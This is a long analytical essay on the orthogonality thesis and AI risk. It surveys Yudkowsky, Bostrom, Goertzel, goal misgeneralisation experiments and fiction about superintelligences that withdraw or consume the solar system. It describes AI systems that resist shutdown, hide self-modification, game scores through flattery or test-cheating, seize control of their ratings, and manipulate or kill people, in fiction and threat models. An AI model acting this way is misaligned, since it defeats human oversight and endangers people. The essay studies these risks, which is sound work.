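Writers on AI risk have sometimes drawn conclusions that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) imagines a company that builds a superintelligence with the sole objective of minimising spam email. The machine decides it is safest to take control of the planet and kill everything that might get past its filter. It may understand why people object, much as an introvert can understand why other people enjoy large parties, but the objection gives it no reason to stop. The example illustrates the thesis well, but the essay also holds that superintelligent AI would be indifferent to us "by default", and that its objectives will "in all likelihood"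 be orthogonal to ours unless someone deliberately designs it to share our values. The thesis can't support those claims, because it doesn't cover how machines acquire their goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this move a "switcheroo" that may lead people to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

Even on the modest version of the argument, anyone who expects a superintelligence to treat people well needs a reason other than its intelligence, such as the way people made it.

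### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known defenders of this view, but he first argued against it. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a December 1996 message to an email list, he defended the statement that "the Powers will be ethical", using "Powers" to mean the superhuman minds of the future. He began with how goals depend on one another. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, crossing the room has no point, so a mind benefits from being able to question its goals. Most human goals, he argued, ultimately rest on something that evolution or upbringing put there without any justification. A superhuman mind would question those as well, and would look for a goal that justified itself.

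Yudkowsky called this goal the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every observer. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. He also warned against building fixed rules into the machines, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, because such rules might override what the machines had discovered about ethics.

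By 1997 he had an argument that building a superintelligence was right even for someone who doubted that life had any meaning. He reconstructed it, with some embarrassment, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays from 2008 on the website Read the Sequences. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others. If none are, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then

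p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so it can't affect a choice, and people may as well act as if life certainly has a meaning. Working out what the meaning is seemed too hard for humans, so the right thing to do was to build, as soon as possible, a mind that could work it out.

In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical. But he now thought they might take us apart anyway, because efficiency might require it, and he still wanted to go ahead.

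The doubt that eventually undermined Yudkowsky's position occurred to him in 2000 and seemed minor at the time, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute. If no moral truth exists that would move every mind, a machine built to look for one might kill everyone, and the people it killed would certainly have objected. For them, the second term of the formula is (1 − p) times a catastrophe, which counts heavily against building the machine.

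Yudkowsky gave up this view slowly. He began to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences got no motives from pure logic, which he considered unlikely. That made him think about how to write a morality into a machine in practice, without relying on a mysterious rightness. As he described in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, the fallback plan also let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent, while carrying on much as before.

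He finally gave up the old view a year or two later, while trying to write a science-fiction story. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any thinking. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an optimisation process. He now pictured a mind as machinery that links possible actions to their outcomes, together with a ranking of those outcomes, known as a utility function. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer the world somewhere else, and no part of it would search for the correct ranking. He concluded that his own design of 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers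 with no programs to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to believe he had been wrong to think of "should" as a force that binds any mind that understands it. His essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* uses physics to argue against that idea. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is something that happens inside it. If one system hears an argument and then does X, it should be possible to build another that hears the same argument and does Y. Therefore, no argument can persuade every possible mind.

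That argument is convincing about which minds are possible, but it doesn't show that the second system would be as intelligent as the first. Someone could also build a machine that rejects sound proofs in arithmetic, and it would be bad at arithmetic. A person who believes in moral truth can say that a machine unmoved by a sound moral argument is making the same kind of error.

### Moral truth

Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, even a mind that knew everything could have any desires at all. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In his essay on the singularity, Chalmers pointed out that if Kant is right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion could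 bring a "morality explosion". He leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain. He also doubted that every AI would keep its goals separate from its reasoning in the way Hume's view suggests.

Bostrom drew support from Hume but did not depend on him. Even if some beliefs motivate people on their own, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its design could also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

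Bostrom also allowed that there could be objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but a good planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man always prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because such a man could still be superb at planning, and a machine's power depends on its planning.

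The weakness of this reply is that Bostrom defined intelligence so narrowly that the thesis comes close to being true by definition. A moral realist can still ask whether a mind far better than ours at physics, strategy and psychology could miss moral facts that ordinary people see. If people discover moral facts by reasoning, as they do mathematical facts, it would be strange for such a mind to miss them, but the failure would be easy to explain if recognising them takes sympathy or some acquaintance with suffering.

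An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) raises another problem for the Kantian. Even if rational agents converge on the same values, that would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine could be extraordinarily efficient at manipulating the world without being such an agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the human example of high-functioning psychopaths, who are unmoved by moral arguments. A Kantian can answer that psychopaths are not fully rational, but that does not protect the people who have to deal with them.

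Moral truth would protect people from a superintelligence only if it exists, the machine finds it, the discovery changes what the machine does, and the truth favours keeping people alive. In 1998 Yudkowsky had already lost confidence in the last condition, though he was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical. Moral realism is a reason not to be certain that a superintelligence would be indifferent, but it is a poor safety measure.

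### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it is any use in an argument about danger. They reduce the usual argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities taken much further, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

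They argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout does not help. Human beings can reflect on their goals, so a machine with general intelligence could too. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might think it over and stop, and they ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep its goal, but they doubt that it would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but a chess program models nothing beyond the board.

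The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and expects that it sometimes would. But he thinks it would almost never change them as a result because, as Bostrom argued, it would judge any new goal by the old one. He allows for unusual cases. Suppose that a still more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return for obedience, it offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser then rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

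Müller and Cannon complained that writers on AI risk let a Go-playing superintelligence think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but never let it think that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that the machine can consider the second thought but will reject it as false, because to a mind that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements, whether about utility or about the moon being made of green cheese. He admits that this reading assumes value is relative to an agent's goals, which a moral realist denies, and he leaves that question partly open.

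The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. It would have had a more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until something worthier came along. His reply is correct, but only by the definition of "final goal", so it doesn't show whether a real machine would have such a rigid final goal.

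Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals. But a person who gives up counting sand usually does so because she cares about other things, such as company or not wasting her life. A machine with only one goal would have no such reason to give it up. A machine with many competing tendencies could change a great deal through reflection, and how it changed would depend on the tendencies it started with. Reflection might strengthen an existing concern for people, but it is hard to see how it would create one.

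Their point about chess programs has also become much weaker since 2021. A single AI model can now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on the internet, so skill at reaching goals is no longer limited to board games.

### Minds that grow up among people

All of this concerns which minds could exist, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the important question was which goals are likely to go with which kinds of intelligence in practice. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) observed that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries that it will. He complained that Bostrom and his allies argue that disaster is possible and then talk as though they had shown it to be probable.

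Goertzel thought that a mind picked at random from all possible minds quite possibly would not care about people, but that the first generally intelligent machines would not be picked at random. People would design, use, teach and talk to them, and those machines would in turn shape their successors. Through these dealings with people, he thought, such a system might absorb complex human values without anyone writing them down. He regarded the paperclip problem as a weakness of one approach to AI, in which engineers give a machine an explicit quantity to maximise. He also suspected that machines that tried to keep their goals fixed would lose out to machines that built successors quite unlike themselves.

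This is the best of the objections, because it concerns how machines will actually get their goals. But Goertzel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded. He tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level machine with friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably end up abandoning those goals. If so, raising the machine among people would protect them only for a while. His remark about competition makes this worse, since the winning machines would be those that put the least weight on keeping their original values.

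In his 2011 essay "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", the novelist Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, argued that people are unlikely to build machines with a will of their own because they have no use for them. He thought people want machines that recognise and respond to human needs, not a self-driving car that argues with them about where to go. Bostrom had admitted much the same about the machine that makes park benches.

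Stross is probably right that few customers want a machine that looks after its own interests. But the paperclip maximiser would suit them in that respect, because it would sacrifice itself for a few more paperclips. If it tried to survive, it would do so only because it can't make paperclips once someone has switched it off. Customers who don't want a wilful machine may also still want an independent one. A business that wants a machine to run a project for a month without supervision has to let it make plans, get round obstacles and keep going when things go wrong.

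### Goals that nobody chose

Stross's argument also assumes that people get the machine they set out to build. In Bostrom's 2003 description of the paperclip disaster, the machine gets the wrong goal because a programmer makes a serious mistake. With today's methods, a machine can end up with the wrong goal even if every programmer does what they meant to do, because nobody writes the goal into the machine.

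Developers start with a neural network, which contains a huge number of adjustable values. These values are random at first, so the network's behaviour is useless. The developers give it a task and score the result. An automatic procedure then adjusts the values slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over a vast number of repetitions, the network becomes good at the task. No one specifies its goals at any stage, and developers can't simply read them off the finished network's values.

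One problem is that the score may not measure exactly what the developers want. If people rate a system's answers, training reinforces whatever they rate highly, including flattery and confident mistakes that they fail to notice. If a program checks whether software passes its tests, training reinforces passing the tests, by cheating if that is easier than fixing the software.

The other problem can arise even when the score is perfect. A score measures only what the system does in training. Two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training get the same score, so the score gives no basis for favouring the one the developers intended. The difference appears only later, when the system meets a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

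In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a simple video game to show that an AI system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for something its developers didn't intend. They trained a system to run through an obstacle course and collect a coin, which was always at the far end during training. When they moved the coin, the system still dodged obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end, which in training had always worked as well as reaching the coin. The failure became much rarer when the researchers varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels, so developers can correct a mistake like this if they think of it in time.

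Natural selection produced a similar result in humans. It favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, and it gave us a liking for sugar and sex, which worked well enough for most of history. People now drink diet cola and use contraception, and few feel that they are neglecting their real goal. They understand what selection favoured, but knowing this doesn't make them want it.

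None of this makes an AI that wants paperclips likely. A goal that comes out of training has to produce the behaviour that developers reward, so it will usually be related to what they wanted. But a goal can resemble concern for people without giving their welfare any weight of its own. For example, a system whose real goal is high ratings will be helpful and pleasant as long as helping people is the best way to earn them. If it could take control of the ratings itself, it would have no further use for the people who gave them. Such a system is fully indifferent to human welfare, even though its developers may have honestly tried to make it helpful.

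### What language models add

Goertzel wrote before language models took anything like their present form, and in some ways they support his view. To predict what people will write next, a network has to learn a great deal about what people value, fear and find cruel, which makes it very far from a random mind. Earlier writers worried about how anyone could define human welfare precisely enough to put it into a program. A language model has a serviceable grasp of the idea before its developers begin to train it as an assistant, and they can build on that. Language models have also made it hard to believe a popular version of the paperclip story in which a machine takes a carelessly worded order literally because it doesn't understand what people mean.

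Bostrom's argument never depended on that kind of misunderstanding. The superintelligent spam filter knows what people would say about its plan. A language model's knowledge of ethics shows that it can predict what a decent person would say, but not that this knowledge motivates it. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and indifference, and a model that has learned from it can write a convincing murderer as well as a convincing nurse. It uses the same abilities for both characters, which is roughly what one would expect if ability and goals can vary separately. Vinge once hoped that a mind made from scratch might escape the rivalry that evolution bred into human beings, but a mind made from human writing has learned about that rivalry from the text.

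Developers bring out the helpful character in a second stage of training, which again depends on scores and has both of the problems they bring. Developers also increasingly train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where the score depends on success and may have nothing to do with kindness. It will take experiments to find out whether the habits learned from human writing survive a great deal of this training.

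Language models therefore make a completely alien goal less likely and a slightly wrong one more likely. A system with a slightly wrong goal would act as though it cares about people in every situation its developers thought to test, but might not in others. If a weak system does this, people can notice and retrain it. A superintelligence would be harder to correct, and its own inventions would keep putting it in situations that no one had been able to test.

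## Stories in which the machines withdraw

What a superintelligence does to people it doesn't care about depends on what it wants. In one group of stories, it wants something that has nothing to do with people, so it stops dealing with them and leaves. Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, gave this idea its fullest treatment in *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981. He wrote it as a scholarly edition from 2047, with introductory material, two lectures by a computer and an afterword by a scientist who knew the computer.

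### Golem XIV

Lem's work, which appears in English in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, begins with an arms race. The United States wants a computer that can out-think any general, and American officials take the lack of evidence for a rival Soviet computer as proof that it is highly secret. The machines soon begin breeding their own successors, and a federal computer network, working at night when demand is low, produces sixty-five generations in barely a decade.

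The builders want obedient machines, so instead of teaching them ethics they build loyalty to the President and the national interest into their structure, much as evolution built the sex drive into people. Professor Eldon Patch warns that an advanced enough computer could question every value its makers had instilled, and would find a way around any order it couldn't openly defy. Officials ridicule him.

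Golem XII tests a general's intelligence and then refuses to work with him, so its owners take it apart. Its replacement, Golem XIV, is supposed to help draw up the annual plans for nuclear attack. It announces its "total disinterest" in Pentagon doctrine and America's world position, and doesn't change its mind when the staff threaten to dismantle it too. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), accepts nine months of instruction and then stops answering anyone. The programme has cost $276 billion and produced philosophers instead of military planners. The Pentagon lends the two surviving machines to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures to invited scholars while Annie stays silent.

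Golem finds disarmament uninteresting, and the plea for it in the book comes from another machine, Supermaster. Golem is also not entirely open. A retired general complains in the introduction that it turned itself from its builders' machine into its own builder without telling them. Golem replied to a congressional committee that Daedalus hadn't told King Minos what feathers and wax could do.

In the last lecture Golem explains why it doesn't share human concerns. It argues that the instinct for self-preservation is older than intelligence, which evolved later to help animals stay alive. Intelligence can stop serving that purpose, and engineers can build a mind that never served it. Golem also traces love to survival. An animal doesn't know why its body needs food or a mate, so evolution uses feelings to make it act, and compassion is selfishness extended to creatures like oneself. A mind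 that can inspect its own workings doesn't need such feelings. Golem has no love and doesn't want any. It also does without a fixed personality, because a character limits a mind to a narrow range of concerns: "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it."

Lem held the last idea himself. In a comment on the book, he wrote that he had concluded, while working on the lecture, that a brain can be separated from a personality. On Lem.pl, his official website, he agrees with much of what Golem says about the accidental origin of human beings but rejects its view that human emotion is redundant.

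Golem's argument gives an evolutionary reason to think that intelligence can exist without love or a wish to survive, but it leaves open what such a mind would want. Golem says that it has no tasks, no heritage and no feelings, and asks what else it could be but "a philosopher on the attack". But a mind with no wants at all would do nothing, so it wouldn't take up philosophy either. Lem gave Golem curiosity about existence as a final goal, rather than deriving that goal from intelligence.

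Curiosity is also Golem's reason to leave. It describes a ladder of possible minds, in which minds on different rungs cannot communicate and a mind that climbs cannot return. Near the top, thought needs increasingly dense matter. The mind becomes a body smaller than the Moon, with its electrons forced into the atomic nuclei as in a neutron star, and is eventually close to collapsing into a black hole. Golem wonders whether that collapse might be a way out of the universe. It suspects that Annie has already started to climb.

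At 2:10 a.m., a few hours after this lecture, Golem and Annie both draw extra power. Nine minutes later, both have gone silent for good. Investigators find hardware damage, which most of them think the machines caused deliberately so that nobody could revive them. Richard Popp, the scientist who writes the afterword, can't say whether they went somewhere else or died trying to reach a higher level of intelligence. Life for everyone else goes on much as before. A few scientists feel orphaned, many people are relieved, and the public soon forgets.

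### The plot against the machines

The book contains two assurances that such machines are harmless. In the foreword, Popp's colleague Irving Creve writes that they have no interest in power and so will not take over. Golem tells its audience that people are free to smash the thinking machine: "It will not counterattack; it will not even defend itself." In his afterword, Popp casts doubt on both assurances.

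A secret group called the Humanity Salvation Squad, or "Hussites", plans to drive a truck full of dynamite under the building. First the truck's brakes jam, and then a radio transmitter breaks down. The two people in charge of the next attempt get meningitis, an exploding gas tank burns their replacements, and finally the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four of the group. Each accident is worse than the last and happens farther from the building.

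The Hussites then make an atom bomb, avoiding telephones and radios because Golem can listen in. They plan to explode it in the Nevada desert and pretend to have a second one in a city, to force the government to destroy the machines. The bomb is on the road when the driver hears on the radio that Golem is dead. The leaders suspect a trick, wait for months, quarrel and eventually split up.

Popp admits he has no proof, but he blames Annie. He thinks Golem would have held the plotters off so subtly that they never noticed a pattern. This suggests that Popp didn't quite believe Golem's promise not to defend itself. Annie treated the plotters the way someone at a desk treats flies, brushing them away and then swatting them when they came back, since "it is not man's habit to go into the motives of flies". Popp is fairly sure that the blackmail, had it worked, could have ended in catastrophe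 for people. He takes the last lecture as a hint that the two machines had decided to leave instead.

Annie is a better example of indifference than Golem, the more famous character. Golem slows its speech down for its listeners and shows them something like good will. Annie wants only to be left alone, and if Popp is right, she kills four people who don't leave her alone. She needn't hate them to do this, because an explosion would interrupt her thinking. One commentator in the 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity expected that minds that had gone beyond our view would still have to protect their physical supports from "outraged humanity". A withdrawn machine is therefore dangerous for as long as it runs on hardware that people can reach.

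### Other departures

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, people and their machines seem to have disappeared together. The few hundred travellers who missed the disappearance live on an empty Earth some fifty million years from now, and they can't agree on what happened. One blames alien invaders and another thinks humanity killed itself. A man who left shortly before the end believes the human race outgrew the world. The survivors are free to start again if they can stop fighting. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of explanations for the absence of visible aliens, cites the novel for its hint that transcendence might look like a catastrophe from outside.

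Vinge built the separation into the laws of physics in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Thought and travel can be faster farther from the centre of the galaxy, and superhuman minds called Powers can live only in the outermost zone. Most Powers deal with lesser civilisations for a few years at most and then fall silent. People closer to the centre keep trading and quarrelling, partly using devices from the Powers' zone that they don't understand.

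The exception is the Blight, an ancient Power that human researchers wake by accident in an abandoned archive. Nearly all the other Powers are harmless, but the Blight takes control of whole worlds, uses their inhabitants as instruments and murders another Power. People can stop it only with a weapon that pushes the slow zone outward, which ruins many civilisations along with the Blight.

The machine in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) withdraws only by losing interest in people. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family, is dangerous to people while it still needs something from them. It recruits and manipulates a group of criminals to help it merge illegally with its other half, and it kills several people who get in the way. Afterwards the combined mind is, in effect, the whole computer network, and it has picked up signals from another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. It has no plans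 for humanity. Case, the hacker who helped to free it, collects his pay, buys a new pancreas and liver, and goes back to work.

In Iain M. Banks's novels about a civilisation called the Culture, a species that avoids destroying itself tends eventually to "Sublime", according to the SF Encyclopedia, leaving the material world for a state that Banks says little about. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows the final days before one such departure, while less advanced species compete to scavenge what the departing civilisation will leave behind. Some who Sublime stay in touch with the material world, such as the Dra'Azon, who still guard certain dead planets.

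A conversation in Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) comes closer to Golem. Whenever anyone builds a "perfect" AI, with none of its makers' outlook, it Sublimes at once. The Minds that run the Culture stay and care for people because they inherited some of the Culture's character. Like Lem, Banks treats departure as natural for a pure intellect, and neither writer explains why a mind with no inherited wants would want to leave.

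The machines in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) leave although they are fond of people. Samantha, an AI operating system, falls in love with her user Theodore. She is also talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other systems keep growing until human conversation is agonisingly slow for them, and then they leave together for somewhere beyond matter. Theodore is left with an old friend, whose own system has gone too, and he writes a kind letter to his former wife. The ending is the gentlest of the group, but it doesn't show how the company that sold Samantha responds. The company would presumably try to release a replacement that couldn't leave.

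### The transcension hypothesis

John Smart, an American futurist, has argued that advanced civilisations really do leave. His transcension hypothesis starts from the trend for the most complex things in the universe to appear in ever smaller and denser places, from galaxies to planets, living cells, brains and computer chips. Each does more than the last with a given amount of space, time, energy and matter. Smart expects the trend to continue until a civilisation's computing approaches the density of a black hole, by which time the civilisation has gone inward and in effect left the visible universe.

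The speed of light gives some support to the idea that machines would withdraw, because no signal can travel faster. A signal takes about a twenty-fourth of a second to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, but crosses a one-centimetre computer more than a billion times faster. Signals between the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years to arrive. A civilisation that mainly wants to think quickly would therefore gain little by expanding into space.

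Golem's ladder, which has a black hole at the top, amounts to an early version of the hypothesis. Other writers have been less confident about this way out. According to the SF Encyclopedia, David Brin's *Heaven's Reach* (1998) suggests that black holes may be the way to transcendence, but hints that the process really turns ambitious species into raw material for the universe.

Smart offers his hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such an old and large galaxy. If every advanced civilisation turns inward, we will see no sign of them, however many there have been. Golem similarly tells its audience that alien civilisations are not signalling to us and that we mistake the side effects of their work for violent natural events. The idea is older than both, and *Fermi's Paradox* traces it to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky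 and treats Smart's version as a variation.

The silence is weak evidence for any of this, because we would see the same empty sky whether advanced civilisations always withdrew or had never existed within range. But it is evidence against a galaxy with many old civilisations, some of which expand.

### Would they all go?

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation spreading in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He considered this one of the few things people could predict with reasonable confidence, so he rejected Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations exist but are too strange for us to interact with.

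A civilisation could also turn inward and still expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that it would have reason to send out probes, to observe and to keep copies of what it values in case of disaster at home. The probes would need little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in less than a day if they wasted little. At that speed probes could cross the galaxy in some ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever reached this stage.

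Smart's defence is that advanced civilisations deliberately avoid sending messages and probes, because these would make younger societies develop along the same lines and leave them with less to contribute. That requires advanced civilisations to care how others develop, so it doesn't support the prediction that indifferent minds will leave. It also requires nearly perfect agreement among civilisations. If a thousand have arisen, and each has a 99 per cent chance of never sending out anything that spreads, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

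The same problem arises on Earth with far fewer machines, since a single one that stays, like the Blight, can decide what happens to everyone left behind. A machine that leaves is also useless to whoever paid for it, so its developers would change the design or training until they got one that stayed. Lem's Pentagon does this until the money runs out, scrapping Golem XII and ordering a successor. People will therefore mostly end up living with superintelligences that don't prefer to leave, even if most possible ones would.

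Departing machines could also do a good deal of damage on the way out. Golem and Annie leave using only nine minutes of extra electricity, which seems inconsistent with a lecture in which the higher rungs of the ladder demand the energy of a star. A real machine would probably have to build something first, such as a fleet of spacecraft or the very dense computer that Smart describes. A few small probes would need little material, but a very dense computer could need a great deal even if it were small. A black hole the size of a marble contains about as much matter as the Earth. An indifferent machine that needed that much material would have no reason to spare our planet in favour of another, and ours would be the closest.

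## How indifferent machines could displace people

Computers take matter to build and energy to run, and a superintelligence could use a planet's worth of material and a great deal of energy even if it never left the solar system. It could end human life by taking the land and sunlight that people need to survive. It could also do so less visibly, by leaving people with nothing to sell that would pay for what they need to live.

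### Taking the planets apart

Stross's *Accelerando* is the best-known story in which machines take the solar system's matter for their own use. Most chapters are about a decade apart, and short bulletins report how much of the solar system has been turned into computers. An essay on the website LessWrong, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects these passages. By the middle of the century, self-aware companies and people who have copied their minds into software are breaking up Mercury to make solar-powered computers. Venus is next, followed by Mars and the Moon. Swarms of tiny computers surround the Sun in nested shells, which Stross calls a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. In the novel, matter that hasn't yet been turned into computers is "dumb matter", and this includes much of Earth.

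By the ninth decade, the newest minds, known to humans as the Vile Offspring, are "less overtly hostile to humans, but much more alien" than earlier ones. Their half-built shells already block so much sunlight that plants are dying. The Offspring will soon recycle the Earth to fill a gap, and sensible people are trying to emigrate before then. The last chapter, *Survivor* (Stross, 2005), shows what remains of humanity living around dim, cold stars many light years away. They have all the food and housing they want, but the solar system is closed to human bodies.

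Stross has the order of events about right. Earth receives roughly half a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could collect nearly all the rest without harming us if they left a gap for the light that reaches Earth. If they didn't, harvests would fail long before the machines took the planet apart for its material. Dismantling it would not take them long either, since pulling all of Earth's matter apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week.

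Machines that stayed on the ground could kill people with heat alone, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If machines gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs in sunlight, the average temperature would rise by about 50 °C. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about thirteen years.

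The LessWrong essay argues that humans would probably not survive even as refugees, because a single expansionist machine could take the dim stars too. One reader recalled that in the novel the machines' economy moves too fast for any of them to profit from leaving it. The essayist still found it hard to believe that nobody would send out one self-copying probe. Stross then joined the discussion and said the book was less optimistic than it looked. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the human "survivors" in the ninth are simulations run by Aineko, an AI that looks like a cat.

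Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier estimated how much thinking a solar system's matter could support. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, predicted that competition would push machines to use matter ever more finely, until "every bit of activity is a meaningful computation". He put a human brain at under 10^15 bits of information, and a person with a simulated body and surroundings at about a thousand times more, or 10^18. A city of a million people would then need 10^24 bits. He counted about 10^56 atoms in the solar system and allowed 100 of them for each bit:

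10^56 atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit = 10^54 bits

10^54 bits ÷ 10^24 bits per city = 10^30 cities

Moravec estimated that the visible universe has about 10^22 stars, so one solar system could hold a hundred million cities for every star. He thought the figure conservative, because one physics calculation suggested that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could store about a megabyte.

Most of those atoms are in the Sun, where they would be hard to use, but the point doesn't depend on an accurate estimate. Earth alone has about 10^50 atoms, enough for 10^24 of Moravec's cities, and people have built several hundred cities of that size. A machine that valued only computation would see our planet as almost empty. But Earth has only about a millionth of the total atoms, so the machine would lose very little by leaving it alone.

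### Priced out

In the same essay, Moravec described how people could disappear without anyone taking anything from them. He imagined AI programs and copied human minds sharing a vast computer network and paying for memory and processing time from their earnings. Those that earn too little "shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures", as companies do now.

Human minds would do badly in this market. On Moravec's figures, a person with a simulated body needs about a thousand times as much storage as a mind alone, and would pay about a thousand times the rent if rent depends on storage. The person would also work slowly, like someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few might make a living from art with a human flavour. The rest would have good reason to economise, first by giving up the simulated body and then by replacing their own mental processes with better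 programs bought from the AIs. The mind left at the end "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

People with ordinary bodies could be displaced in a similar way. If a field earns more from solar panels for machines than from wheat, the prices of farmland and bread rise. Even if people could always find something to trade, their earnings might not cover their food. Tractor makers had no hostility toward horses, but their machines helped reduce the number of horses and mules in the United States from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

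Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. Moravec relied on both advantages a year later. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots as capable as mammals in the 2010s, as primates in the 2020s and as humans in the 2030s. He thought that once robots ran the farms and factories, most people would try to earn a living by selling services to one another. But the money for those services ultimately comes from people who work in the basic industries, and the robots that replaced them wouldn't buy services. In the extreme case, the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

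Moravec thought voters would solve this by taxing the robot companies and paying themselves a pension. They would gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth, giving the human race a "long, comfortable retirement". Robots would have no vote. Their software would contain laws that made them want to obey, and law-abiding companies would have to band together against any that broke the law. By competing to please human customers, companies would learn to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

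Under this plan, Earth is kept for humans, and anyone who wants to become a machine must give up their legal rights as a human being, accept a severance payment and go into space. There, former humans and former companies, which Moravec called Exes, would redesign themselves as they liked and compete for room. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably "be eaten", and its matter and energy used for another's goals. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long on Earth before becoming Exes.

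The retirement looks insecure. It lasts only while people can tax beings much cleverer than themselves, and Moravec expected the Exes to develop faster than Earth's economy and to outgrow the laws built into them. He suggested that the law-abiding companies might defend the planet. But those companies would be paying taxes and accepting limits on their growth, so they could easily end up weaker than the Exes. People might also lose control without a fight as their influence slowly declines, which researchers now call gradual disempowerment. If voters are as easy to steer as toddlers, the companies could persuade them to vote for lower taxes.

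Moravec was cheerful about the long term, but his two essays support a gloomier conclusion. Machines that bear people no ill will can displace them through ordinary buying and selling, and people's protection against this is political rather than economic.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Stross and Moravec both wrote about machines that seek to grow. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that machines with modest goals would behave in much the same way. His example was a robot designed only to play chess. He thought that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. It would also try to get more resources and copy itself onto other machines. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

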